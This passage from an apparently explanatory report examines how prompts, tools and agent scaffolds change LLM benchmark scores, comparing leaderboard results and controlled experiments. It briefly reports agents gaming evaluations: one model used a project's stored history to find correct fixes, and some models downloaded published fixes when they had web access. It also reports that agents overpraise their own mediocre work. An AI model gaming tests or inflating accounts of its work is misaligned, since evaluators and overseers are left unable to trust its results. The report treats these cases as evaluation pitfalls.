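Some current models remain very sensitive to their prompts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with a yes-or-no question about each of 154 contract clauses. With the standard set of examples in the prompt, the model answered "yes" 98.7% of the time and got 53.9% right. With only the rule and the question, it got 92.9% right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored above 87% with the same examples. A test that used only the standard prompt would have suggested that GPT-5.4 could hardly do the task.

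The best number of examples also varies by model. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Two examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 0.34 but lowered the larger Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.27.

A prompt can raise a model's score partly by making up for a restrictive test setting. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, asked small open models to reason in very short notes instead of full sentences. On 120 mathematics problems, Phi-4 Mini went from 83 correct answers to 98, while Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 88 to 56. In follow-up tests with a similar request for brevity, much of Phi's gain came from problems where its ordinary reasoning had reached the output limit before finishing. Doubling the limit removed the gain in one round of tests and reduced it in two others.

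Prompt optimisers provide the best evidence that prompting can still improve performance. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) runs a system on a few tasks and gives a language model the full record, including feedback such as compiler error messages. The language model works out what went wrong and rewrites one of the system's prompts. GEPA keeps the new prompt if it does better on those tasks. It then picks the next prompt to revise from those that are best on at least one task, so a useful discovery can survive in a prompt with a mediocre average score.

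Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA, a prompt optimiser, beat reinforcement learning by 6% on average across six tasks, and by up to 20%. Their main reinforcement learning runs used 24,000 attempts at the tasks, and GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer. Across all benchmarks and both models tested, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised scores by 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2, the previous leading prompt optimiser.

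One of the optimised prompts shows where such gains can come from. The task was to write a second search query after a first search had answered part of a question. The original prompt was a single line that named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version was a page long and explained that the first search usually covers only one of the things in the question, so the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the first result gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the whole region, the model should search for the region. A general instruction to think harder supplies none of this. But a person who knew the task could have written much of it, so a one-line prompt is an easy baseline to beat.

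Optimising a prompt doesn't always improve results. Krazius and colleagues compared several techniques on GPT-4o-mini, using 200 questions from each of six datasets. The plain prompt averaged 74.5%, and their optimised prompts averaged between 74.0% and 74.3%. Giving the model the five most similar solved examples for each question raised the average to 78.3%, and the score in elementary mathematics from 54.5% to 66.0%. Their optimiser ran for only three rounds and used only information about which answers were wrong, whereas GEPA also used written feedback. The tasks were also simple questions with fixed answers, which left less to explain.

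A few examples in a prompt can't convey everything, either. In the test on research ideas, small models with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on thousands of labelled pairs, outperformed GPT-5 even when GPT-5's prompt included three examples.

### The same model with and without tools

Wei and colleagues also ran one of the best-controlled tests of a tool. After a model wrote its chain of thought, a Python program recalculated each equation and used the corrected numbers in later equations. The reasoning stayed the same, so the difference in score came only from correcting the arithmetic.

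| Model | GSM8K | GSM8K with calculator | MAWPS | MAWPS with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion parameters | 4.4 | 6.9 | 19.1 | 42.7 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 14.3 | 17.8 | 57.9 | 69.3 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 56.9 | 58.6 | 93.3 | 93.5 |

On MAWPS, the calculator more than doubled the weakest model's score but barely helped the strongest model, which rarely made arithmetic errors. On the harder GSM8K, it didn't help the weakest model much, because that model usually failed to work out which calculations to do. A tool can only fix the kinds of errors it was built for, and better models may no longer make those errors.

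Sprague and colleagues took this further by separating planning from calculation. They had models write each mathematics problem as a short Python program, which served as a plan. The model then either answered straight away, worked through the program step by step, or had a Python interpreter run it. For logic problems, an automated theorem prover replaced the interpreter. Working through the steps was much more accurate than answering straight away, and using the outside program was more accurate still in most cases, even though plans it couldn't parse were scored as wrong or as random guesses. So chain of thought helped mainly by making models carry out the steps accurately, which ordinary software does better. The models tested were from 2024, and software's advantage on simple arithmetic has probably shrunk since.

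Developers now often publish two scores for a new model on the same benchmark, one with tools such as web search and code execution and one without. Both scores come from the same weights, so comparing them is more informative than comparing different models, such as Toolformer and GPT-3. But they isolate the effect of tools less well than the calculator test does, because a model with tools usually takes more steps and writes more text. Part of the gain may come from this extra inference compute, and only a test that gave both versions the same compute budget could separate that part from the effect of the tools.

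A model with search may also find a benchmark's questions or answers online, much as RETRO could copy from overlapping text. Code execution carries less of this risk if the program has no internet access. A single "with tools" score for search and code execution doesn't distinguish between answers the model calculated, researched or found in a copy of the benchmark. Separate scores for each tool, with pages about the benchmark blocked, would be easier to interpret.

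The score without tools is also an imperfect measure of the model. A developer that trains a model to search for facts or run code has less reason to train it to work without those tools. A large gap between the scores with and without tools could therefore mean that the tools are very useful, or that the model has come to depend on them. The score with tools better predicts what users will get from a product, provided that the product offers the same tools.

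## How agent scaffolds work and what leaderboards show about them

An agent's scaffold runs the model in a loop until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Design choices in this loop can change the score, which makes agent leaderboards hard to interpret.

### One cycle of an agent

A language model retains nothing between calls, so at each step it has only its weights and its context, the text that the scaffold assembles for that call. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare the scaffold to a machine's controller because it determines what information reaches the model and what happens after an error. The table follows one cycle of an agent working on the SymPy bug described earlier.

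| Step | What happens | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| Build the context | The scaffold combines its instructions, the bug report, a description of the tools and the record of earlier steps | How much of the record to include |
| Call the model | The model asks to run the line that crashes | Which model to use, and how much reasoning to allow |
| Read the action | The scaffold finds the command in the model's output | What format to require, and what to do if the output doesn't fit it |
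| Run the tool | An isolated environment, or sandbox, runs the line | Which tools to offer and what they may change |
| Filter the result | The scaffold keeps the error message and cuts the rest of a long printout | How much output to pass on |
| Update memory | The scaffold adds the command and the error to the record | What to keep in full, summarise or store in a file |
| Check the work | After an edit, the scaffold runs existing tests | Whether to check every step, only the final result, or nothing |
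| Continue or stop | A new cycle begins unless the model submits its fix or reaches a limit | How many steps, how much money and how many retries to allow |

A poor choice at any step can spoil good work by the model. If the scaffold can't read a valid command, the attempt may fail, as happened when Agentless misread Gemini's output. If the scaffold keeps only the start of a long output, it may cut off the error message at the end.

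Models can now take in far more text at once, but deciding what to include is still difficult. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) reports from a software development retreat that models typically focus on only part of a long context. One participant keeps the file of standing instructions under 200 lines.

### A bare loop and a full product

mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and little else. The model searches, reads and edits files with typed commands, and the scaffold adds each result to the record. Evaluators often use it to compare models because it contains little that anyone could have tuned to one of them. It can also be very effective. Vals AI lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold, though contamination makes any high score there hard to interpret.

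Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and OpenCode, an open-source alternative, run the same basic loop but add many other parts to it. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* describes parts such as hooks, which run a fixed command at set points, and procedures for recovering from errors. Several others help mainly with long tasks.

A planning list breaks the job into smaller tasks that the agent ticks off. The scaffold keeps putting the list back into the context so the goal doesn't get lost in pages of tool output. On longer jobs, the scaffold can keep the plan in a file. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) describes an Anthropic scaffold in which a first agent wrote a list of features and set up a progress file, and a coding agent then worked through the list over many sessions.

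Subagents keep side work out of the main context by running their own loops in separate contexts and returning only their results. WarpGrep, a search subagent sold by the company Morph, runs up to eight tool calls at once and returns only the relevant passages, so the main model doesn't have to read the files WarpGrep rejected. Morph reports that WarpGrep adds about two points on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of software tasks.

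Context compression shortens a record that has grown too long. In compaction, the model writes a summary that replaces the earlier steps. Trimming deletes items such as old tool results. A context reset starts a fresh agent with only a handover note. All three can discard information that turns out to matter later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that reduces this risk by storing the full record outside the context, where the agent can look up earlier passages.

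Verification can mean running tests, opening the finished program in a browser or asking a second model to review it. A second model is useful because, as Anthropic found, agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. A separate reviewer also starts out lenient. Anthropic's reviewer found real faults but approved the work anyway, and its prompt needed several rounds of changes before it judged work reasonably. Making the reviewer stricter was still much easier than making the first agent critical of its own work.

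### One model, many scores

In a widely quoted example of a scaffold's effect, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in SWE-agent, an academic scaffold, and 55.4% in Claude Code. The lower score comes from Scale Labs' leaderboard, *SWE-Bench Pro*, and has a margin of error of ±3.6 points. Scale built the benchmark and ran that test itself. Zhang and colleagues took the higher score from a Morph page that no longer shows it, and Quesma (2026) also lists it, marked as self-reported.

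Several others have tested the same model on this benchmark. In *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro*, Joobandi (2026), writing for Augment Code, compared three products, including the company's own, Auggie. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) used Terminus-2, another scaffold with only a command line, in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)*, a collection of published results, includes two more scores.

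| Scaffold | Source | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Scale Labs | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Joobandi | 49.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Wizwand | 50.2% |
| Cursor | Joobandi | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 | CAIS | 51.4% |
| SWE-agent | Wizwand | 51.6% |
| Auggie | Joobandi | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | Quesma, self-reported | 55.4% |

SWE-agent and Claude Code each appear twice, with scores nearly six points apart in both cases. Much of the 9.5-point gap could therefore come from who ran the test and how. The middle six scores, each from a different scaffold, are within about two points of each other, which is too close to rank them. Joobandi attributes Auggie's lead over Claude Code to better code search, but a two-point lead in one run could easily be chance.

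Other models' scores vary much more with the scaffold. CAIS ran OpenAI's models in both Terminus-2 and Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. GPT-5.4 rose from 50.5% in Terminus-2 to 54.7% in Codex, GPT-5.4 mini from 38.3% to 50.7%, and GPT-5.4 nano from 37.4% to 52.1%. GPT-5.4 nano in Codex therefore outscored the full GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2. For GPT-5, the gap between the two scaffolds was about 25 points. One plausible reason is that OpenAI trained these models to use tools like those in Codex. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, scored 56.7% in Terminus-2, above the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

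Some of the largest gaps are on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that tests models in several scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues report that on its *SWE-bench Verified Mini* board, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's general-purpose agent. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, but a 34-point gap is 17 tasks, far too many to attribute to chance. Unlike the general-purpose agent, SWE-agent was built for repairing code, so these gaps reflect the use of an unsuitable scaffold more than the difference between two good ones.

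Changing the model can matter just as much. HAL's *Claude Code* page lists four Claude models run in that scaffold on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. Their scores range from 42.2% for Opus 4.1 to 77.8% for Opus 4.5.

Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on the full SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. Epoch thinks scaffolds matter most for weaker models. Results in Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* fit that view. Claude Opus 4.5's score varied by 1.2 points across three scaffolds, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5's varied by 7.6.

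Some accounts give a range of 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic released two models under that name, in June and October 2024, so part of the 20-point difference may come from different model weights rather than different scaffolds.

### What else differs between two scores

GPT-5's scores on SWE-bench Pro show how much a result can change without a new scaffold. In Scale AI's first tests, GPT-5, running in SWE-agent, solved 23.3% of the tasks. Scale AI had limited each attempt to $2 and 50 turns, and acknowledged that this held the models back. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, an early version of the leaderboard, listed GPT-5 at 36.3% on its high reasoning setting, with no cost limit and up to 250 turns. Scale AI described that result as initial and subject to change, and the current leaderboard lists 41.8% for the same model and setting. Anyone who compared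 the first score with a later one from a commercial product would have wrongly credited at least 18 points to the product's scaffold.

Scale's current leaderboard still mixes conditions. Scale ran some models with the old limits and others without them, and it used mini-SWE-agent for the top five entries and SWE-agent for most of the rest. The SWE-bench maintainers' main leaderboard mixes conditions even more, because it ranks simple loops alongside systems that make several attempts and review them. Even one evaluator's scores may not be comparable across dates. Epoch AI, for example, substantially upgraded its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

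A scaffold can also make cheating easier. The SWE-bench Pro tasks came with each project's full history of changes, which included the correct fix. Morph describes a bug report in which a user of mini-SWE-agent found Claude Opus 4.6 exploiting this history on 21 of 100 tasks. SWE-agent hid the history when it listed files, so a model was less likely to find it there. CAIS removed the history and blocked access to GitHub, the website that hosts the projects, before running its own tests. Scale hasn't said whether its mini-SWE-agent entries used a corrected version.

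The interface used to access a model can also affect its benchmark score. Epoch AI cites a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer service agents, through MiniMax's own interface than through a standard one. A scaffold that uses the standard interface would look much worse for reasons unrelated to its design.

A developer can also tune a scaffold to one model, or to the benchmark itself, to raise the score. On Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* leaderboard, Kimi K2.5 ranks highest when run in Kimi CLI, its own developer's scaffold, and slightly lower in Claude Code, where it costs about three times as much. Epoch therefore recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products to find out what AI can do. Willison points out, however, that a leaderboard that gives every model the same prompt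 makes a fair comparison but doesn't measure the quality of different scaffolds.

Most of these scores also come from a single run. DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, uses a better method. According to Epoch AI's page on it, every model uses mini-SWE-agent and each configuration runs all the tasks four times. But repeated runs don't correct for faulty tasks, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

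Scaffolds with similar scores can differ greatly in cost. In a test by the research centre imec, which Morph summarises, the open model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 33 of 64 tasks in Codex for $22.80 of computation, and 32 in Claude Code for $45.00.

### Automated search for better scaffolds

A language model can rewrite a scaffold because a scaffold is ordinary software. The search for a better scaffold works much like GEPA, the prompt optimiser, but it can also change the tools, memory and retry rules.

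Zhang and colleagues report that one such search method, Agentic Harness Engineering, raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0% without changing the model. Another method, Meta-Harness, reached 76.4% by searching over the scaffold's code. Engineers can also find such improvements by hand. The software company LangChain raised a fixed model's score on the same benchmark from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing the prompt, adding checks and adjusting the code between the model and its tools. This gain was larger, but it started from a much lower score.

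Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks, so a rise of 7.3 points means six or seven more tasks solved. As with optimised prompts, some of the gain may be luck unless the final test uses fresh tasks. Success with other models or on other benchmarks is better evidence of a real improvement. Zhang and colleagues say that Agentic Harness Engineering transferred to other model families, but that LangChain's tuned scaffold scored lower with a different model.

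Newer models have since passed these scores. Morph lists Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, at 89.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version. Morph's *Best AI Model for Coding (September 2026)* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so there is room for improvement again.

### What Anthropic removed and kept

A new model can also make part of a scaffold unnecessary. Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineer at Anthropic, describes this happening with a scaffold that builds whole applications from a short request. It used three agents: a planner that expanded the request into a detailed specification, a generator that wrote the program, and an evaluator that clicked through the running program as a user would and reported faults.

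Rajasekaran first compared this scaffold with a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both and asking each to build a program for making retro video games. According to yx-yan, in *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the full scaffold took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked finished, but its game didn't respond to the controls. The full scaffold produced a playable game with some faults.

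Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the scaffold by cutting many parts at once. This made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran next removed one part at a time.

| Part | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | To stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from ending tasks early as its context filled up | Dropped with Opus 4.5, which no longer did this |
| Sprints | To keep long builds coherent by working on one feature at a time | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
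| Planner | To turn a short request into a full specification | Kept, because the programs had fewer features without it |
| Evaluator | To find faults in the running program | Kept, but moved to the end of the build |

With Opus 4.6, the generator worked coherently for over two hours without sprints. The evaluator was no longer needed for tasks the model could already do reliably, but it still helped with harder ones. In one run, which took about four hours and cost $124, the scaffold built a music production program, and the evaluator found that the record button didn't capture sound and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline.

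This account is good evidence that the resets were no longer needed, since the behaviour they were meant to correct had disappeared. The evidence for the other changes is weaker because Rajasekaran judged a few programs by using them and reading the logs, and the move to Opus 4.6 came in the middle of the work. Rajasekaran expects better models to make some parts of a scaffold unnecessary and to make new parts worth building for harder tasks.

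## Experiments that change only the scaffold

Two leaderboard scores for the same model often come from different test conditions as well as different scaffolds. In 2026, several groups ran experiments that kept the model and tasks the same and changed only the scaffold. Some measured gaps of more than 20 percentage points, while others found almost no difference.

### The claim that scaffolds matter more than models

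Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, which take many steps of tool use and error recovery, the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice between models of similar ability. They don't claim this about short tasks or about models of very different ability.

To test the idea, they ran each of three models in each of three scaffolds and looked at the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread. It has three parts:

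total variance = model + scaffold + interaction

The model part measures how far apart the models are after averaging over scaffolds, and the scaffold part measures how far apart the scaffolds are after averaging over models. The interaction is what remains, and it is large if a scaffold helps some models much more than others.

Each model attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice in each scaffold. The minimal scaffold kept the full history in context, passed raw error messages to the model and didn't retry failed tool calls. The improved scaffold summarised old steps, offered fewer tools with shorter descriptions, and retried failed tool calls. The full scaffold also checked each step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

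| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. By the formula, the scaffold accounts for about 88% of the variance in these nine averages, the model for 3% and the interaction for 9%. Zhang and colleagues instead report that scaffold variance was 7.8 times model variance, but they include the interaction in both variances.

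The size of the scaffold effect is convincing, because all three models improved at each step and the two runs agreed closely. But the split between model and scaffold effects depends heavily on which models and scaffolds were tested. Zhang and colleagues chose models that a coding leaderboard placed within a point of each other, which limited how large a model effect they could find, and they built the scaffolds to differ. The models' ranking also reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds, but three of those reversals depend on a gap of half a point, or one task in 200 attempts.

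### Experiments that found large effects

The largest gap comes from changing how an agent submits its work. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent scaffold, on 350 software tasks. In a minimal setup, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text file that lists which lines to alter. In the full setup, it edited the files directly and the test software produced the patch. The score rose from 19.3% in the minimal setup to 71.2% in the full one. An earlier version of the paper reported 19.1% and 73.4%.

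Most of this gap came from formatting. In the minimal setup, 69% of the patches had errors such as wrong line numbers and could not be applied to the code. Of those that could, about 62% solved the task, compared with about 72% in the full setup. The patches that could be applied may have been for easier tasks, but the model could fix far more bugs than its first score suggested.

Zheng and colleagues then compared seven scaffolds with working connections, running each three times with each of three models. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and by 10.2 with each of the other two models. Much of the difference came from GenericAgent, a scaffold designed to use few tokens, and a modified version of it. Without those two, the gaps fall to 10.3, 4.4 and 5.6 points. The models also differed widely, with averages from 54% to 77% across the seven scaffolds,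 so these results don't support the idea that scaffolds generally matter more than models.

Outside coding, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that may require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting data. The experiment compared three scaffolds:

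- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which separate roles plan the task, carry it out and review progress.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a full plan before it can use any tools.

The largest gap was 28 points. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater. These figures exclude attempts disrupted by a software error in Anthropic's interface, which mostly affected the two planning scaffolds. Counting those attempts as failures halves the gap to 14 points. A third analysis, limited to questions that every combination had completed at least once, gave gaps close to the smaller ones found by counting the disrupted attempts as failures.

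ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds. It had an interactive browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The two planning scaffolds shared the same tools and improved Opus's results by similar amounts, so the tools may explain much of the 28 points. But a scaffold's structure can matter too. On the easier level, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 23% with planner-then-executor, well below its scores with the other two scaffolds.

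The evidence from τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, is much weaker. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. Changing the scaffold moved one model's success rate by up to 26.7 points, but that is a difference of only four tasks, because each pairing of model and scaffold attempted just 15 tasks, once each. None of the differences was statistically significant.

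Their other experiment shows more clearly how a scaffold can hide differences between models. It used a data collection task in which the standard scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. With this scaffold, all seven models produced identical, correct data. When the models had to do those steps themselves, four still scored 100%, GPT-4o scored 40%, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero.

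### Experiments that found small effects

*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested whether models solve more tasks in scaffolds built by their own companies, as many users assume. It used 80 tasks, mostly from private code that the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 did 1.25 percentage points worse in Anthropic's scaffold than in deepagents, a neutral one (48.8% vs. 50.0%). GPT-5.5 did 1.25 points better in OpenAI's scaffold than in deepagents (55.6% vs. 54.4%).

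These results don't show that the scaffolds were equally good. The 95% interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Opus and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5. The 80 tasks also weren't a random sample. Arjmandi drew them from a larger set and included all 24 tasks on which the two companies' systems had disagreed in a first round.

A difference between scaffolds is hard to interpret without knowing how much scores vary between identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured this variation by repeating identical tests on SWE-bench Verified. According to Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, scores from ten runs of the same setup spread by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation can be larger on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), scores from repeated attempts at one machine-learning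 task typically varied more than the average scores of six model-scaffold pairings.

Liu and Han therefore compared changing the scaffold with rerunning the same test. They used seven models and three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. Their harder set contained the 45 tasks that human annotators had estimated would take over an hour to fix. The table shows how many of these tasks each of four models solved in each run.

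| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37 and 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24 and 23 | 21 and 20 | 27 and 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 23 and 24 | 26 and 24 | 21 and 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11 and 10 | 15 and 13 | 11 and 11 |

In the median comparison, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of these tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold was consistently best, and the three scaffolds' average scores across all seven models were within 1.5 points of each other.

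A larger set of 445 tasks gave more precise results for four of the models. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of only 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is much stronger evidence of a small effect than Arjmandi's result, because the interval excludes a two-point difference. Scaffolds still differed clearly with some individual models. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the harder set.

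Dan and colleagues ran their scaffold test on SWE-Bench Pro V2 with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether an attempt passed, the model for 2.7%, the scaffold for 0.3% and the interaction between model and scaffold for 0.4%. None of these explained the remaining 65%, which includes luck.

This 0.3% can't be compared directly with the 88% from Zhang and colleagues' grid, because the 88% is a share of the variance between average scores, which leaves out differences between tasks and between individual attempts. The ratio of the scaffold's share to the model's is easier to compare, and it still shows a real disagreement. The scaffold's share was about 30 times the model's in Zhang and colleagues' grid, but only about a ninth of the model's in Dan and colleagues' test.

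### Why the results disagree

How well the model and scaffold connect explains more of the disagreement than anything else. The largest gap came from patches that couldn't be applied. OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B has a similar cause, since some of the model's responses hit the output limit and OpenCode didn't let it continue. The experiments that found small effects mostly compared finished products that already handled such problems.

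Zhang and colleagues' minimal scaffold lacked several ordinary features of those products. In the logs, the model often reached a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier information or broke something else. All three of their scaffolds limited the model to 50 steps and 4,096 output tokens per call. GPT-5.4 solved only 63.5% of their tasks in the best of the three, while Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, solved about 75% of Liu and Han's tasks in mini-SWE-agent. The two sets of tasks differ but have roughly the same mix of difficulty. The grid therefore probably measures the benefit of fixing a restrictive setup more than the difference between two good scaffolds.

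The evidence is mixed on whether the scaffold matters more for longer tasks. In Starace's experiment, the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's best and worst scaffolds grew from 6 points on the easier level to 17 on the harder one. But Liu and Han found no consistent advantage for any scaffold, even on tasks that would take a person more than an hour. Context management may matter more when the record of the agent's work no longer fits in the model's context window. Liu and Han cite another experiment in which better context management nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could take in only 20,000 tokens. None of these comparisons covers projects that take an agent many hours, where the scaffold could have a larger effect.

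On coding tasks, stronger models seem to depend less on the scaffold. Qwen 3.6-flash had the lowest scores and the widest range in Zheng and colleagues' main comparison, and Inkling, the weakest of Dan and colleagues' three models, was the only one with a gap above two points. Some of this is the ceiling effect noted earlier, since Kimi K3 already solved 96% to 98% of the tasks. On GAIA's harder level, however, Opus had a slightly larger gap than the much weaker Haiku, 28 points against 26, after leaving out the interface errors. Starace had turned off extended reasoning for every model, so the planning scaffolds may have replaced reasoning that Opus would otherwise have done itself.

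Small samples explain some but not all of the apparent effects. With 45 tasks, Liu and Han would detect a true difference of about 12 points only half the time. With 445 tasks, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. The τ-bench result could easily be due to chance, but the gaps in Zheng and colleagues' comparison are less likely to be, because each average comes from 1,050 attempts.

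Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Arjmandi's average for Opus combined 61 tasks in code repositories, where Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind, with 19 programming contest problems, where it was 23.7 points ahead. A difference this large between the two types of task would be unlikely by chance. But Arjmandi chose the split after seeing the results and rightly treats it as a pattern to test in a new experiment.

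Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, also found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total. In *Pairing Matters* (2026), the best of six scaffolds for each model missed 10 to 16 tasks that the same model solved with at least one of the others. This could mean the scaffolds have different strengths, but trying six scaffolds also gives a model six attempts at each task. Liu and Han found that the tasks only one scaffold solved differed from one run to the next, so many of these extra successes may come from the additional attempts.

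### Similar scores at very different costs

For some of the models Liu and Han tested, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much. The cost depends on how much text the scaffold sends with each step, how much of the earlier record it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. A scaffold that sends very little per step can still be expensive if the model needs many more steps.

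*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a much larger gap in tokens. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another scaffold. Success rates across the three scaffolds tested differed by at most 8 points on 50 tasks. Part of the token gap may arise because the scaffolds count tokens differently. The gap in cost is probably smaller than the gap in tokens, because providers charge less for input they have recently processed.

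Spending more doesn't reliably bring better results. When Zheng and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on all 350 tasks, it solved 81.7% in Hermes Agent for a total of $36, 76.1% in ZeroClaw for $99, and 71.5% in GenericAgent for $12. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 43 of 80 tasks both in Codex, for $84, and in the paper's own scaffold, for $38.

Simple accounting errors can distort cost comparisons. Some scaffolds include previously processed text in their count of input tokens, and others list it separately. Arjmandi's first version treated all scaffolds alike, which overstated the cost of deepagents by roughly five to eight times. After correction, deepagents still cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's scaffold with Opus 4.8. But 58 runs on the Anthropic account had no record of their token use, and depending on where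 that spending belongs, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3.

### Gains from tuning a scaffold

If someone improves a scaffold by testing it repeatedly on a benchmark, part of the gain may apply only to that benchmark. Zheng and colleagues used Meta-Harness, the automated search method mentioned earlier, to improve GenericAgent. Its scores rose by 2.8 points with GLM 5.1, 6.6 with Qwen 3.6-flash and 3.4 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. However, the search used results from the same 350 tasks as the final test, and Zheng and colleagues caution against treating the gains as a fair comparison. The gains with all three models suggest that the changes weren't specific to one model, but they don't show whether the changes would help on new tasks.

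An automated search can also pick a scaffold that scored well by chance. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) examined searches for scaffolds that solve competition mathematics problems. These searches typically compare candidates on only about 100 questions, because each evaluation costs between $1 and $10. The paper concludes that with so few questions, random variation mostly determines which scaffold wins.

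Ordinary product development doesn't necessarily raise scores either. Liu and Han cite a study that ran 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold with the same model and found no significant improvement, although token use nearly doubled. The new releases may have improved things the benchmark doesn't measure, such as convenience for users.

### What a sound comparison must fix and report

A fair test has to use the same model version, reasoning setting, tasks, and limits on time and steps for every scaffold. Researchers also have to decide whether tools count as part of the scaffold. Someone choosing between two products may want to compare them with all their tools, but an experiment on the structure of the agent's loop should use the same tools throughout.

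Experimenters need to be especially careful with internet access, because agents can use it to look up the published fix. When Liu and Han first allowed access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the fix in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and blocked all access except to the model. Scores can also depend on whether the code's stored history includes later changes. Removing these changes lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8.0 points in one of Zheng and colleagues' tests.

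Evaluators should also check the connection before interpreting the score. Counting invalid patches, cut-off responses and failed tool calls would have exposed the largest problems described above. Evaluators should say how they score unfinished work. In Arjmandi's experiment, 22 of the 81 attempts stopped by the time limit had already produced a correct fix, and the original plan would have counted those 22 as failures.

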